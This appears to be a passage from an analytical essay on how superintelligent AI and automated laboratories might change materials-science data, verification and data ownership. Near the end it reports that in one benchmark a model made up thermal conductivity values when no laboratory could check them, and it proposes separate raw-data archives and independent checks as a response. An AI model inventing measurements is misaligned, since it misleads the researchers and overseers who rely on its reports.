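If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that thought can replace most experiments, old data would become much more valuable. A superintelligence would benefit from the raw files as well as the papers, because an X-ray pattern that a chemist summarised in one line may contain peaks the chemist ignored. Simulated results might be so easy to produce that nobody would store them. There might be few new measurements, each used to settle a question the AI had already narrowed down. Outsiders would then have little independent evidence, since a single measurement may persuade only people who can follow the reasoning behind it. But some of the shortcuts Yudkowsky and Soares suggest use many quick tests, so the number of measurements could still rise.

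Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up within limits, with AI systems directing a great deal of laboratory work. Measurements would then become very plentiful for properties that can be tested quickly, but remain scarce for those that take years to test. In one year, a thousand laboratories as fast as Tokyo's could make about 350 million samples, while a ten-year test begun on the same day would still have nine years to run. Designers might rely too much on properties that are quick to measure because they had so much more data about them.

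If experiments limited the speed of progress, proposed materials would pile up while laboratory time stayed scarce. DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) already describes hypotheses as easy to produce and experiments as the new bottleneck. The owners of furnaces and microscopes would have a lot of bargaining power over the owners of AI systems. Records of failures would also be very valuable. If ten laboratories each tried the same 100 unworkable recipes, they would run 900 experiments that sharing results could have prevented.

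### What molecular instruments would not make plentiful

If molecular manufacturing worked and microscopic instruments were very cheap, measurements of composition, structure and short-term behaviour would be extremely plentiful. A bridge, for example, could contain billions of sensors that detected every crack. Some kinds of data would still be scarce.

Data on long-term ageing would be scarce, because no sample of a new material can be older than the material itself. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science kept a piece of carbon steel under load for more than 40 years to see how it would creep. Tests at higher temperatures can replace much of this waiting, but engineers still need old samples to check the results. Faster progress could make the problem worse. If developers replaced every alloy after a year, nobody would have a ten-year-old sample of any alloy in use, although there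 would be less need for one if the products were meant to last only a year.

Rare failures are easier to study in small things than in large ones. To be 95 per cent confident that a part fails less than once in ten million hours, engineers need about 30 million hours of use without a failure, assuming the failure rate stays constant. They could accumulate those hours in six weeks with 30,000 microscopic bearings on a chip, but would need over 300 years with ten aircraft running day and night. Molecular manufacturing would therefore produce plenty of failure data about the small parts it makes, but much less about big machines made from them.

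Effects on living things also take time to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, usually appears decades after people breathe in the asbestos that causes it. A superintelligence might recognise a dangerous fibre from its shape, and tests on cells could confirm some of its suspicions within days. It would be much harder to show that a new particle is harmless over a lifetime, and people would rightly refuse to let an AI expose thousands of them to it as a test.

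The behaviour of whole systems can surprise designers who understand every part. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out, mainly from laboratory measurements, that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Nobody had yet observed the damage. But in 1985 British scientists reported that far more ozone was disappearing over Antarctica each spring than anyone had predicted. The models had left out chemical reactions on cloud particles in the very cold polar air. A superintelligence might have thought of the clouds, but because there is only one atmosphere, nobody could have tested the full effect without causing it.

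### Public archives and private laboratories

DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the work of thousands of laboratories because the Protein Data Bank is free to use. The archive is so complete partly because journals and funders required scientists to deposit their structures. They set those rules long before anyone knew how valuable the data would be to an AI company.

Materials data are more divided. The Materials Project and X2DB are open, but a major collection of measured crystal structures requires a subscription, and QuesTek's alloy databases are private. Publishers also control which papers software may read. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* calls for broader licences so that researchers can extract data from more papers. If a superintelligence could learn a great deal from old records, their owners would have a reason to charge much more for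 them.

Governments are paying for some new data. AZoM's *SLAC'S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes how a US national laboratory is contributing to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. But private investments can be far larger than a typical research grant. CuspAI raised $450 million in July 2026, about 130 times the Arkansas grant. If companies pay for most of the new laboratories, they will probably keep most of the new data private, especially the results of failed experiments, because sharing those would help competitors avoid the same mistakes.

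Huerta and colleagues argue that chemistry should not depend on commercial AI services whose training data and failures are hidden. Some of them work for NVIDIA, which makes the open models they recommend, and others for Lila Sciences, which runs its own automated laboratories. Their argument is still good, but open models would solve only part of the problem, because a company can release a model and withhold the measurements it was trained on. Outsiders could then use the model's predictions without knowing whether a particular one was based on 1,000 samples or none.

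### Whether outsiders could check

Outsiders can check a formal proof on a computer, but to check a claim about a new material they need a sample and an instrument. For some claims, these are enough. A customer who buys a steel bar can test its strength by pulling it until it breaks, without seeing any of the manufacturer's data.

Claims about reliability are harder to check, because they depend on tests that the customer did not see. Suppose a bad alloy has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the manufacturer tests it 20 times, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. If the manufacturer then reported one pass and 19 failures, everybody would be warned, but if it reported only the pass, the alloy would seem reliable.

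Robots could make this kind of selection easier to detect, since they can record every experiment automatically. At the end of each day, a laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of its records. This is a short code calculated from the files, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. The data could stay secret, but an inspector could later confirm that nobody had removed failed experiments. A dishonest company could still hide unfavorable tests by running them in another laboratory, so inspectors would also need to know every laboratory it used.

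Inspectors could check a database by repeating a random sample of its experiments. If 1 per cent of the results were wrong, repeating 300 experiments would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, whether the database held a million results or a billion. This would take the Tokyo robot less than a day and the chloride laboratory about six weeks. The inspectors' equipment would also have to be similar enough to the original that a different result would suggest an error rather than a difference in equipment. *Beyond Structure* (2026) recommends that researchers check separately whether a model works only within one laboratory or also on other equipment, which would help with this.

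Public laboratories would need enough equipment of their own to do such checks. If only AI companies had microscopes that could image individual bonds, nobody else could confirm what those companies had built.

### When AI systems choose the experiments

People would still set the goals, at least at first, but an AI might choose millions of experiments that nobody had individually approved. The resulting record would be better in some ways than the one human researchers produce, because it could include all the failures.

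The data would also be narrower. An AI looking for a strong alloy would soon stop testing weak ones, although one of them might make an excellent magnet. Chen and colleagues warn that sparse data already bias models towards the areas that researchers have explored most. Human scientists also choose experiments selectively, but thousands of them, with different interests and odd ideas, have spread their work over many subjects. If a few AI systems with similar training chose most of the experiments, they might all neglect the same areas.

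One remedy would be to choose some experiments at random, as Shizume and colleagues did for their coatings. A laboratory that made 1,000 samples a day could choose 50 of them this way, using only 5 per cent of its capacity. The results would show how often the AI's predictions failed for samples it had not chosen, and would also be useful to people with other goals.

The AI should not be the only source of information about its own results. In Discovered Materials' benchmark, one model made up thermal conductivity values when no laboratory was available to check them. Instruments could send raw readings directly to a separate archive, where the AI could interpret but not change them. That would not help if the AI had chosen a misleading test or prepared the wrong sample, so people or an independent AI would also need to examine some samples.

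Experiments that an AI's owner has no interest in running are harder to make up for. A company that wants a better battery will ask its AI to measure how much charge the battery holds, but it has much less reason to test how the battery's dust affects fish. Governments already make chemical companies pay for some safety tests, and they could require an AI laboratory to reserve part of its capacity for tests that a regulator chooses.
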